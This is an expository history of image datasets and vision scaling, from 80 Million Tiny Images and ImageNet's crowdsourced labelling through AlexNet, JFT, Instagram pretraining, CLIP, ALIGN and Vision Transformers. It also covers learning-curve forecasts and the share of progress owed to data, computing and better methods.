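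The final collection had about 2.3 million photographs, mostly of landscapes, cities and travel, and took up 396 gigabytes. Storing it would have cost about $60 at the 2009 disk price of 15 cents a gigabyte. The program only needed to find similar photographs, so nobody had to label them, and two researchers could assemble a collection about 250 times the size of Caltech-101.

### Eighty million tiny images

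Naming objects requires labels. In 2008 *80 million tiny images*, by Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, used the easiest labels to obtain, the search words themselves. The words came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them from general to specific. Over eight months, a program entered WordNet's non-abstract nouns into seven image search engines and downloaded up to 3,000 pictures for each. After it removed blank pictures and duplicates found for the same word, 79,302,017 images remained, for 75,062 nouns.

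The program shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Torralba and his colleagues had first tested how well people could recognise images at that size. People's accuracy at identifying 15 kinds of scene in colour pictures fell by only 7% compared with full resolution. They also spotted cars better in the tiny pictures than the best programs of 2006 did in the originals.

To identify a new picture, the program looked for its nearest neighbours, the most similar pictures in the collection. The simplest measure of difference between two pictures is

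*D*² = sum of (*a* − *b*)² over all 3,072 numbers

where *a* and *b* are the values at the same position in the two pictures, and each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values. Comparing every picture in full would have taken too long, so the program first compared summaries of 19 numbers, the most that would fit in the computer's memory for 79 million images. It then compared the best 16,000 candidates in full. A more forgiving measure worked better. It first shifted, resized or mirrored the candidate to fit, and then let each pixel move by up to two places in any direction.

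Each of the 80 nearest neighbours then counted as a vote for the word it was found with and for the more general terms above that word in WordNet. A picture found with "chemist" also counted for "scientist", "person" and "organism". Wrong labels tend to scatter over many unrelated words, so the right answer can win without a majority, especially at the more general levels. For a photograph of a vise, many of the neighbours showed some other kind of device or instrument.

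Torralba and colleagues repeated the tests with collections ranging from 7,900 images to the full 79 million. They measured how often the program ranked a picture containing the object above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Scores rose with the number of images, but the dataset had to be multiplied in size to make a noticeable difference. With all 79 million images, the program scored 0.87 for people, 0.85 for cars, and 0.70 for both birds and flowers.

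They also forecast the score for a collection as large as Google's image search, which then covered about two billion pictures, 25 times as many as theirs. They did this by extending their curve in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of pictures. This is reasonable for 1.4 more orders of magnitude, but the line must bend eventually, because the score cannot exceed 1.

The program was good at recognising people, who appeared in 23% of the images, or about 18 million. It was about as good as a Viola-Jones-style face detector at picking out pictures with people from 1,018 search results. Viola and Jones had needed fewer than 5,000 marked faces, so simple matching with unchecked labels used thousands of times as many pictures to reach a similar result. The comparison slightly favours the detector because it had the full-resolution pictures, although it could only find faces turned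 towards the camera.

### How noisy the labels were, and why MIT withdrew the set

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, estimated that only 10% to 25% of the tiny images for a typical word showed what the word meant. In a test on 16 kinds of animal, matching tiny images worked better after people had removed the wrong ones. Comparing local details in full-size images worked better still, and beat tiny-image matching even when limited to 100 images per category. For this task at least, clean labels and more pixels helped more than a larger number of images.

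Worse, automatic labelling attached slurs to some images, and this went unnoticed for more than a decade. The slurs were among the WordNet nouns that the collecting program had searched for. In 2020 Abeba Birhane of University College Dublin and Vinay Prabhu of the company UnifyID found thousands of images labelled with racist and misogynistic insults, according to Lero, Birhane's research centre. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* mentions nearly 2,000 pictures labelled with one racial slur, as well as photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

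Torralba, Fergus and Freeman apologised, took the dataset offline and asked other researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they said they could not repair the collection by hand because it was too large and the pictures were so small that people could hardly recognise what they showed. CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark drawn from the same images, remained in use. It has only 60,000 pictures, which people had labelled separately.

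### How ImageNet got its labels

Fei-Fei Li, by then at Princeton, wanted a picture collection with the breadth of WordNet and labels that people had checked. She planned to find 500 to 1,000 correct, full-size pictures for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts, about 50 million in all.

The project's programs collected candidate pictures by sending each concept's synonyms to several search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the programs also added more general words, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per concept on average. Only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check every candidate.

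The team first considered employing students. Fei-Fei and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, a 2017 retrospective, give the calculation for 40,000 concepts with 10,000 candidates each, three checks per picture and two pictures a second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

The work would have taken 19 years without sleep. (Their slide has an extra zero in the number of seconds, but the 19 years are right.) At $10 an hour, it would have cost about $1.7 million. They then considered letting programs do part of it, but decided against this because machine-made labels could only be as good as the best programs of the time, and the dataset was meant to help build better ones.

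The solution was Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched in 2005 on which people perform small tasks for small payments. Workers saw a set of candidate pictures with a definition of the concept, and selected those that matched. Since they made mistakes and also honestly disagreed, several workers judged each picture. The number depended on how difficult the concept was. At least ten people voted on a first sample of pictures for each concept, and from these votes Deng and colleagues calculated how far to trust any combination of answers:

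| Votes | Chance that the picture shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 85% | 69% |
| 2 yes | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 46% | 49% |

For the remaining pictures, the program kept collecting workers' votes until they reached a set level of confidence. A picture of a cat might need two votes, and one of a Burmese cat five. Other people checked a sample of the labels and found that 99.7% were correct.

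The 2009 paper described 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries went through more than 160 million candidate images and kept about 14 million. In 2009 the team had expected to reach 50 million within two years. That forecast was more than three times the actual total, even though the team already had the word list, the search programs and the workers in place.

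### What labels cost

Deng and colleagues did not publish a price per label, but other figures from the period give a rough idea of the cost. Lecture slides from Brown University show a typical yes-or-no task, "Is this a dog?", that pays the worker one cent. They also cite a 2008 project by Alexander Sorokin and David Forsyth that labelled 100,000 images for $5,000, or five cents each. According to the slides, higher pay doesn't reliably improve the answers and can attract cheats.

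These prices give a rough estimate of the cost of labelling 1.2 million photographs, the size of the training set that AlexNet later used. If one candidate in ten is correct and each candidate needs three votes, workers have to give 36 million answers, which would cost $360,000 at a cent each. ImageNet's workers judged many pictures in one task, so the real cost was probably much lower. If a one-cent task covered ten pictures, the labels would cost $36,000. Storing the same photographs on disk cost about $27 in 2009, so even on the lower estimate, labelling cost more than a thousand times as much as storage.

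A laboratory with a good grant could have paid $36,000 in the 1990s, but the web then had far fewer photographs to search, and no marketplace offered tens of thousands of workers for a few minutes each. This probably explains much of the seven-year gap between when computing for a dataset of this size became affordable and when ImageNet appeared.

More detailed labels cost even more. For a later competition, the ImageNet team wanted to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 pictures, which meant 80 million answers. They saved work by asking general questions first, because if a picture contains no animal, nobody needs to ask about cats, dogs and horses.

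### AlexNet

From 2010 the ImageNet team held a yearly competition using part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and the main score was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The best entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Continuing that trend would have given an error of about 23% in 2012.

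Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Their network, now known as AlexNet, was a convolutional network of the type LeCun had trained on postal digits in 1989, but with eight layers and 60 million parameters. The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, relied on image descriptions that people had designed, like the 480-number summary in the hole-filling program.

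Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split the network between the two. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images. By Epoch's formula, it required roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the cards ran at about a third of their combined peak speed.

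The network had 50 parameters for every training image, compared with 1.3 in LeCun's network of 1989, so it could easily have memorised its examples. One remedy was to train it on altered copies. The program stored each photograph at 256 by 256 pixels and cut out a random square of 224 by 224, which it mirrored half of the time. This gave 2,048 possible versions of each photograph. Training used no more than about 90 of them, and rarely the same one twice. Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that without these copies they would have had to use a much smaller network.

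The program also varied the colour and brightness of the pictures, which lowered the share of wrong first guesses by more than one percentage point. The computer's ordinary processor made all the copies while the graphics cards worked on the previous batch, so making them added no training time. Like the distorted digits of the 1990s, the copies contained no new objects, and counting them as data would raise the dataset from 1.2 million images to about 2.5 billion. A second remedy, called dropout, switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each step, so that no unit could depend too heavily on particular others.

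The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. The other results make it possible to compare the effect of the extra data with that of the new method:

| Entry | Training images | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 1.2 million | 26.2% |
| One network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Average of five networks | 1.2 million | 16.4% |
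| One network with pre-training | 15 million, then 1.2 million | 16.6% |
| Average of all seven | Both | 15.3% |

On the same images, the single network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Pre-training on about twelve times as many images lowered it by only another 1.6 points, and part of that may be due to an extra layer in the pre-trained network. A forecaster who knew only the size of the dataset could have explained very little of the improvement in 2012.

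The new method would have done much worse on the older datasets. With Caltech-101's 9,146 images, the same network would have had more than 6,000 parameters per image. Slower chips would also have made it impractical, since one training run would have taken about a year and a half on a computer a hundred times slower. Most of the method dated from the 1980s, though dropout was new in 2012. Graphics chips had become practical for this work in the late 2000s, and the labelled photographs had been available since 2010. The result needed all of these, so we can't tell from the competition how much of it was due to data.

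### How the field changed

Within a few years, most researchers in object recognition had switched to convolutional networks trained on graphics chips, and ImageNet had become the usual dataset for pre-training. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition had fallen to about 3% by 2016.

Fei-Fei and her colleagues expected ImageNet to become a benchmark and lead to breakthroughs, but in their retrospective, Fei-Fei and Deng list the return of neural networks among the unexpected outcomes. The team also put much effort into linking the categories through WordNet, but relatively few researchers used those links. As late as 2017, most researchers still pre-trained their networks on about one million of the 15 million images.

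Krizhevsky and colleagues ended their introduction by predicting that faster graphics chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results. Nvidia was already working on the chips. The bigger datasets were harder to foresee, because ImageNet's 49,000 workers, at their existing pace, would have needed more than a century to produce a billion checked photographs.

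## 2014 to 2021: billions of images and the formulas relating data to accuracy

Between 2012 and 2017, graphics chips became much faster and networks much larger, but most vision researchers still trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, attributed this to the lack of larger datasets checked by people. By May 2018, researchers had published results from 300 million images and then from 3.5 billion, which they used without asking people to label them. A forecaster who extrapolated from 2012 to 2017 would have predicted hardly any growth.

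### Labels from web pages and hashtags

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described an early version of JFT, Google's internal image collection, in 2014. The version that Sun and colleagues used, JFT-300M, had 300 million images from the web. A program labeled them using information Google already had: signals on web pages, connections between pages, and feedback from users. It started with over a billion image-label pairs and kept the 375 million that seemed most reliable, in 18,291 categories.

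About 20% of these labels were still wrong. The program confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses, for example. Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, because nobody had listed everything the images showed. The categories also varied widely in size, with more than two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors. Over 3,000 categories had fewer than 100 images each.

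Facebook's researchers used hashtags as labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) explains that people add hashtags to their pictures so that others can find them, so the tags often name something visible. But a tag such as #repost doesn't describe the picture, and few people tag everything in it. For *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues chose hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet, downloaded public Instagram images that had at least one of them, and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. Their largest collection had 3.5 billion images and about 17,000 hashtags.

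Nobody knows what share of the Instagram labels is wrong, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). Mahajan and colleagues tested the effect of errors indirectly by replacing some hashtags with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. This is good evidence that random errors do little harm in a collection of a billion images. Systematic errors may do more harm, because a network trained on many pictures of glasses labelled "tortoise" can learn the mistake.

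### Google's 300 million images

Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer convolutional network on JFT-300M. Four passes through the images took two months on 50 graphics processors. They then adapted the network to ImageNet, where it named 79.2% of the test images correctly. The same network trained only on ImageNet scored 77.5%, so pre-training on 250 times as many images added 1.7 percentage points.

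The improvement was larger when the program also had to find the objects in the picture. On the PASCAL VOC test, the score for finding and naming objects rose from 76.3 to 81.4 out of 100. Larger networks also gained more. On COCO's everyday scenes, pre-training on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the score of a 50-layer network by 1.9 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3 points.

To measure the effect of dataset size, they repeated the training on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The detection scores rose by roughly the same number of points each time the data grew tenfold:

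score ≈ *A* + *B* × log₁₀(number of images)

This result is less clear than it looks, because each network made four passes through its own sample. Counting repeats, the network trained on the smallest sample saw 40 million images and the one trained on the full collection saw 1.2 billion, so part of the gain may have come from longer training. Training time can matter a great deal, as shown by a network trained on ImageNet that scored 22.2 on COCO after three passes and 34.5 after 150. However, Sun and colleagues had chosen their settings from experience with a million images and were unable to search for better ones, so they thought their results understated the value of data.

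They also checked whether the gain came from having more categories. Thirty million images labelled with about a thousand categories gave a score of 31.2, and thirty million with all 18,291 gave 31.9, so the number of categories made little difference on this test.

A collection of this size almost inevitably contains some of the test images. JFT-300M had near-duplicates of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000, or 11%. Without them the accuracy was 79.3%, practically the same as before. (Mahajan and colleagues give the overlap as 1.78%, but this appears to be Sun and colleagues' figure for duplicates within ImageNet itself.)

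### Instagram's 3.5 billion

Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on between 3.5 million and 3.5 billion Instagram images. They then trained only the final layer of each network on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Training on the largest collection took about 22 days on 336 graphics processors.

Accuracy again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of dataset size, and more steeply for larger networks. But the gain weakened between one billion and 3.5 billion images. Gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, but these also shrank on harder versions of ImageNet with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, where accuracy was still well below that limit. Here, too, the networks given more images had trained for longer, so the trend reflects both more data and more computing.

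The choice of hashtags mattered about as much as the number of images. A network trained on 940 million images, with 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories, scored 83.3%, almost as high as the 83.6% scored by one trained on 3.5 billion images with 17,000 hashtags. On the version of ImageNet with 9,000 categories, however, networks trained with the 17,000 hashtags scored about 7 percentage points higher, because the set of 1,500 was too narrow.

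The best result came from the smaller collection and a larger network. With 940 million images, and all layers adapted to ImageNet, enlarging the network from 193 million to 829 million parameters raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.4%. The same kind of network trained only on ImageNet stayed at around 79.6% whatever its size. The 85.4% was the highest ImageNet accuracy reported as of 2018 for a single view of each picture, so a forecast that the largest dataset would set the record would have been wrong.

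### Matching images to captions

Captions can describe anything, unlike hashtags or categories, which are limited to a fixed list. In early 2021 OpenAI and Google both published networks trained on captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which trained on 400 million images with text from the internet. Google's ALIGN, described in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021), used 1.8 billion images with their alt-text. Earlier caption collections had about ten million examples because they needed more cleaning or human work.

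Both networks used contrastive training, in which a program learns to match each image to its own caption and not to the captions of other images. One part of the program turns the image into a list of numbers, and another part turns the caption into a list of equal size. The program scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. It then multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds the products to get their similarity, which is 1 if the lists are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

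Suppose that a training batch has four pairs, and that the partly trained networks give these similarities:

| Image | "dog on a beach" | "red bicycle" | "bridge at night" | "birthday cake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bicycle | 0.3 | **0.5** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bridge | 0.2 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.1 |
| Cake | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.7** |

The four similarities in bold are for correct pairs, and the other twelve are for wrong ones. In general, a batch of *N* pairs gives *N* correct combinations and *N*² − *N* wrong ones (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). Nobody has to write the wrong captions, because they come from the other images in the batch.

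The program turns each row into probabilities. For an image *i*, the probability of the right caption is

*p* = exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/σ) ÷ [exp(*s*ᵢ₁/σ) + exp(*s*ᵢ₂/σ) + exp(*s*ᵢ₃/σ) + exp(*s*ᵢ₄/σ)]

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*. The constant σ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the program favours the highest similarity. With σ = 0.1, the calculation for the dog is 403 ÷ (403 + 20 + 7 + 3), or 93%. For the bridge it is 55 ÷ (7 + 55 + 55 + 3), or only 46%, because the bicycle caption fits equally well.

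The penalty for each image is −log *p*. This is 0.07 for the dog and 0.78 for the bridge, so the bridge has much more influence on the next adjustment. The program also does the calculation down each column to find the right image for each caption. It then adjusts both networks to raise the similarities in bold and lower the others.

Random guessing would pick the right caption from a batch of four a quarter of the time. ALIGN's batches had 16,384 pairs, and a batch that size may contain hundreds of pictures of dogs, so the networks had to distinguish much finer details to match captions correctly. Large batches can also give the program misleading examples, because a caption from one picture may describe another perfectly well.

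After this training, the network can sort images into categories for which it has had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes the name of each category as a caption, and the network picks the caption most similar to the image. ALIGN reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet in this way, almost as high as Sun and colleagues' network scored after training on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. When Jia and colleagues adapted ALIGN to those photographs, it reached 88.6%.

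Jia and colleagues did little to clean their data. They removed pornography, very small or narrow images, and captions that were too short, too long or contained very rare words. They also removed any caption shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080". Many of the remaining captions were file names. OpenAI was more selective. According to Jia and colleagues, it first made a list of common visual concepts from English Wikipedia.

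ALIGN had 4.5 times as many image-text pairs as CLIP, but did not do better at everything. On COCO, without extra training, ALIGN found a right caption for an image 58.6% of the time, about the same as CLIP's 58.4%. ALIGN found the right image for a caption 45.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for CLIP. The two systems also used different networks, so one can't attribute even this larger difference to the amount of data.

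### The Vision Transformer

Convolutional networks need fewer examples because their designers build in two facts about images, that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object can appear anywhere. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the Vision Transformer, which leaves out most of this built-in knowledge. It divides an image into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels and treats each square like a word in a sentence. In every layer, the network calculates how much information to pass to each square from each of the others, including distant ones. It has to learn from examples which squares are neighbours and how neighbouring squares are related.

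"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" (2020) pre-trained the Vision Transformer on three image collections and then adapted it to ImageNet. When pre-trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the model scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and its "Large" version did worse than its smaller "Base" version. With 14 million images from the full ImageNet collection, the two versions did about equally well. The Large version was clearly better only with the 303 million images of JFT.

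| Network | Pre-training images | ImageNet accuracy | Computing, in core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Large | 14 million | 85.3% | 230 |
| Vision Transformer, Large | 303 million | 87.8% | 680 |
| Vision Transformer, Huge | 303 million | 88.6% | 2,500 |
| BiT-L, a convolutional network | 303 million | 87.5% | 9,900 |

A core-day is one day's work by one core of Google's TPU, a chip for training networks. Trained on the same images, the Large transformer was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network and used about a fifteenth of the computing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that training settings may explain part of the difference in computing.

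Which of the two methods did better therefore depended on how much data they had. A researcher who compared them on a million images would have rejected the one that did better with more data, so results on small datasets can be a poor guide to which method will work better on large ones.

### The learning curve and its hidden floor

The straight lines that Sun and Mahajan found cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The learning curve describes the error instead and does not have this problem:

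error = *a* × *n*⁻ᶜ + error floor

If the part of the error above the floor is *a* × *n*⁻ᶜ, where *n* is the number of training images and *a* and *c* are fitted constants, each tenfold increase in data multiplies that part by 10⁻ᶜ, which is almost exactly one half when *c* is 0.3.

Early measurements give little information about the floor. Suppose that a network's error is 85% with 10,000 images, and that the floor is 5%. The part above the floor is then 80 percentage points, and it falls to 40 with 100,000 images and 20 with a million. A forecaster who has only the first two measurements could fit them equally well with a curve that has no floor and a slightly smaller exponent, *c* = 0.28:

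| Training images | True error, with a 5% floor | Forecast without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 1 million | 25% | 23.8% |
| 10 million | 15% | 12.6% |
| 100 million | 10% | 6.7% |
| 1 billion | 7.5% | 3.5% |

At a million images, the forecast is wrong by about one percentage point, which the forecaster could easily attribute to poor training settings. At a billion images, the true error is more than twice the forecast. The error floor makes up only 6% of the error at the start of the curve but two thirds of it at the end, so forecasters can't measure the floor well until most of the possible improvement has happened.

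### Fitting the curve to ImageNet

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured learning curves for images, speech, translation and text. The work used about 50 years of processor time. For images, they trained convolutional networks on subsets of ImageNet with between one and 800 photographs per category. At each dataset size, they tried networks ranging from 89,000 to 121 million parameters and kept the best.

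With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the networks did little better than guessing. From there up to 800, the error followed a power law, which is the formula above without the floor. The exponent *c* was 0.309 if a network had one guess per image and 0.488 if it had five. Ten times as much data roughly halved the error with one guess and cut it to about a third with five. Forecasters using the same networks and photographs could therefore predict quite different rates of progress if they chose different scoring rules.

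Hestness and colleagues found exponents from about 0.07 to 0.35 for the main measures in the four fields, whereas existing theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. The lowest were for predicting text, where ten times as much data reduced the error measure by only about 15%. The team had no explanation for the differences, so a forecaster has to measure the exponent for each task.

The power law held only if the network grew with the data. For images, the best number of parameters rose by a factor of about 3.7 for every tenfold increase in data (in proportion to *n*^0.573). A network of fixed size eventually stopped improving as data was added. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

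Hestness and colleagues expected error to reach a floor that more data could not lower, but they did not reach one on any real task. Wrong labels in the test set are one likely cause of such a floor, because even a perfect program would lose points on them. Mahajan and colleagues asked five people to review the mistakes of a network trained only on ImageNet, and the reviewers accepted so many of its answers that its accuracy rose from about 80% to 87.5%.

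The fit also covered a short range. It ran from 25 to 800 photographs per category, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the Instagram collection was more than 3.6 orders of magnitude larger than the top of that range. Mahajan's network had an error of 20.4% when trained on ImageNet alone. Extrapolating from that error with the exponent of 0.309 would have given a forecast of under 2% for 3.5 billion images. The actual error, with only the final layer trained on ImageNet, was 16.4%.

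This back-test does not quite match the formula's conditions, because Instagram pictures with hashtags differ from ImageNet's photographs and the network did not grow as the formula requires. The formula may well have been right about a billion more ImageNet photographs, but nobody could obtain those, and anyone who wanted a thousand times more images in 2018 had to take them from somewhere like Instagram.

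Hestness and colleagues also found that better network designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. They suggested that researchers could therefore compare designs on small datasets, as long as these were large enough for the power law to apply. The Vision Transformer is a counterexample, since it had higher error than convolutional networks when trained on smaller datasets but lower error when trained on larger ones.

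### Three billion images and networks of different sizes

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) extended the measurements to JFT-3B, a dataset of nearly three billion images sorted into about 30,000 classes by a partly automatic process. The Vision Transformers it tested had between 5 million and almost 2 billion parameters and were trained on up to three billion images. Training took from less than one core-day to more than 10,000.

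They fitted the error to training compute, not to the number of images:

error = *a*(*C* + *d*)⁻ᵇ + error floor

*C* is the compute used by the best combination of network size and training time. The constant *d* is included because even a program with hardly any training gets some answers right. The fit was a plain power law over slightly more than two orders of magnitude of compute. Beyond that, the largest networks did worse than the power law predicts, so the formula needs a floor. To use the formula, a forecaster has to assume that researchers will increase network size, data and training time together.

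In their detailed results, Zhai and colleagues also separate the number of distinct images from the number of samples seen, which the studies of 2017 and 2018 had not done. The next table shows results for a transformer with 303 million parameters. After pre-training, they trained only a final layer, using ten labelled photographs of each ImageNet category. The columns show the number of distinct images in pre-training.

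| Samples seen | 30 million | 300 million | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 million | 49.6% | 49.7% | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| 1.6 billion | 72.2% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| 16.4 billion | 67.2% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

In the first row, dataset size makes almost no difference, although the network with 30 million images saw each one nearly three times. In the second, 300 million images seen about five times each were as good as three billion seen at most once. The largest collection gives the best accuracy only in the last row, where the network with 300 million images had seen each one about 55 times. Too much repetition can also lower accuracy, which fell by five percentage points between the second row and the third for the network with 30 million images.

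New images are most useful to developers with enough compute to train for longer than the existing images allow. A forecaster who expects training compute to grow has some reason to expect larger datasets too, but a larger dataset without more compute would do little to improve accuracy.

Network size also limits how much accuracy improves with more data. A transformer with 5.5 million parameters reached an accuracy of at best 51.6% with 30 million images and 52.1% with three billion. The accuracy of one with 303 million parameters rose from 72.2% to 81.5% over the same range. The small network also had to process nearly 100 times as many samples to match the accuracy of the large one.

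Size accounted for only part of the benefit of JFT-3B. Networks trained on it did about 1% better than those trained on JFT-300M, even before the JFT-300M networks had finished their first pass through the data. At that point no network had seen any image twice, so the images or labels in JFT-3B must have been better in some way.

The largest network had 1.8 billion parameters and reached 90.45% on ImageNet, a record in 2021. But with corrected ImageNet labels it scored 90.8%, compared with 90.7% for the previous year's Huge transformer, and Zhai and colleagues suspected that the benchmark was close to its limit. On ObjectNet, a test designed to control for the usual biases in photographs, their network scored 70.5%, below CLIP's 72.3%, even though CLIP had learned from less than a seventh as many images. They thought this was probably because they had adapted their network to ImageNet, while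 OpenAI had not adapted CLIP to it.

### What a learning curve can forecast

A fitted curve can forecast the error for a dataset somewhat larger than those already measured, if the benchmark, the method and the kind of images stay the same. This helps a company decide whether to collect ten times as much data. The use is fairly narrow, and later researchers have mostly tried to make such forecasts more reliable.

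*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) predicted error from dataset size and network size together, which avoids the mistake of adding data to a network too small to benefit. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), which develops the same work, reports accurate extrapolations for both images and text. *How much data do you need?* (2024) reviews later research, including the finding that the exponent that best fits the known part of a curve can differ greatly from the one that best predicts the rest. To address this, researchers can back-test the curve by fitting it to the smaller datasets and checking how well it predicts the results for the larger ones.

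Estimates of the exponent differ. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) estimated about 0.65 for data when training Vision Transformers on JFT-3B, twice what Hestness and colleagues found for convolutional networks on ImageNet. The networks, images and test all differed, so both estimates may be right. At 0.65, ten times as much data removes more than three quarters of the error above the floor, compared with half at the lower exponent. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) fitted a single formula to many transformers trained on the larger JFT-4B, and it matched well except for the shortest training runs. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) warns that the curves may differ again for satellite images, which come from many kinds of sensor.

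Experiments since 2022 have shown that adding images beyond ten billion improves results on familiar benchmarks very little, and that filtering a collection can change how accuracy rises with the amount of data. Zhai and colleagues had cautioned that their conclusions might not hold beyond the scale they studied or for other types of network.

A curve that is accurate for one task may be misleading about another. Mahajan and colleagues found that pre-training a program on a billion Instagram images instead of ImageNet lowered its score for locating parts of the human body from 67.0 to 65.3, although the same pre-training improved its ability to name objects. They suspected that training on hashtags improves a network's ability to recognize what is in a picture at the expense of its ability to locate it.

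Researchers also could not have predicted zero-shot classification from a 2017 learning curve. Hestness and colleagues measured how quickly a network improved at sorting photographs into a thousand categories as it was given more labelled examples of each. Extending that curve to any number of images would not have shown that, within four years, a network would sort the same photographs using only the categories' names.

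## 2009 to 2022: how much progress came from data, computing and better methods

The standard ImageNet training set stayed at about 1.28 million photographs throughout the 2010s, but the accuracy of networks trained on those photographs alone rose from under 60% in 2012 to about 87% in 2021. A forecaster who tracked only the number of images would not have predicted this improvement.

### Better results from the same photographs

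In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues tested published networks on ImageNet's original test images and on a new set they created. The table counts only each network's first guess for each image and gives the year researchers introduced each design.

| Year | Network | Original test images | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
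| 2014 | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| 2017 | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The AlexNet figure is for a single network. The winning entry in the 2012 competition averaged the predictions of several networks and scored about 63%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the best result without additional training data at around 87%, for a transformer published in 2021.

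Much of the early gain came from depth. AlexNet had eight layers, VGG-19 had 19 and ResNet-152 had 152. Very deep networks had been hard to train. ResNet solved this by having each group of layers calculate only a correction, *F*(*x*), and add it to the input *x*. If a group can't improve on its input, its correction can stay near zero, so *x* passes through almost unchanged.

Other gains came from training existing designs better. ResNet-50, a smaller network of the same family, scored 75.3% with its original training procedure. The refinements in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), mostly to training, raised this to 79.3% with barely any more computing per image. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, got 80.4% from the unmodified network with a more demanding training procedure. Better training therefore added about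 five percentage points in six years. Sun and colleagues had gained only 1.7 points by pre-training a similar network on 250 times as many images.

The newer procedures also made more use of altered copies of each photograph. AlexNet's program cut squares from photographs of one fixed size. A common later recipe, described in *Neural Characteristic Activation Analysis and Geometric Parameterization for ReLU Networks* (2023), first resizes each photograph at random to between 256 and 480 pixels. A dog that fills the square in one pass can then look much smaller in the next. A network has to train for a long time to benefit from many such copies, so some of the gain from better methods also depended on more computing.

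### Whether the gains were real

Researchers had competed on the same 50,000 test images for years and might simply have tuned their networks to them. If so, the later networks should have lost more accuracy on the new test set. They lost slightly less: 10.7 points for PNASNet, compared with 12.5 for AlexNet. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

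Each point gained on the old images therefore came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. This is good evidence that the progress was real, although Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every network's score by the same amount.

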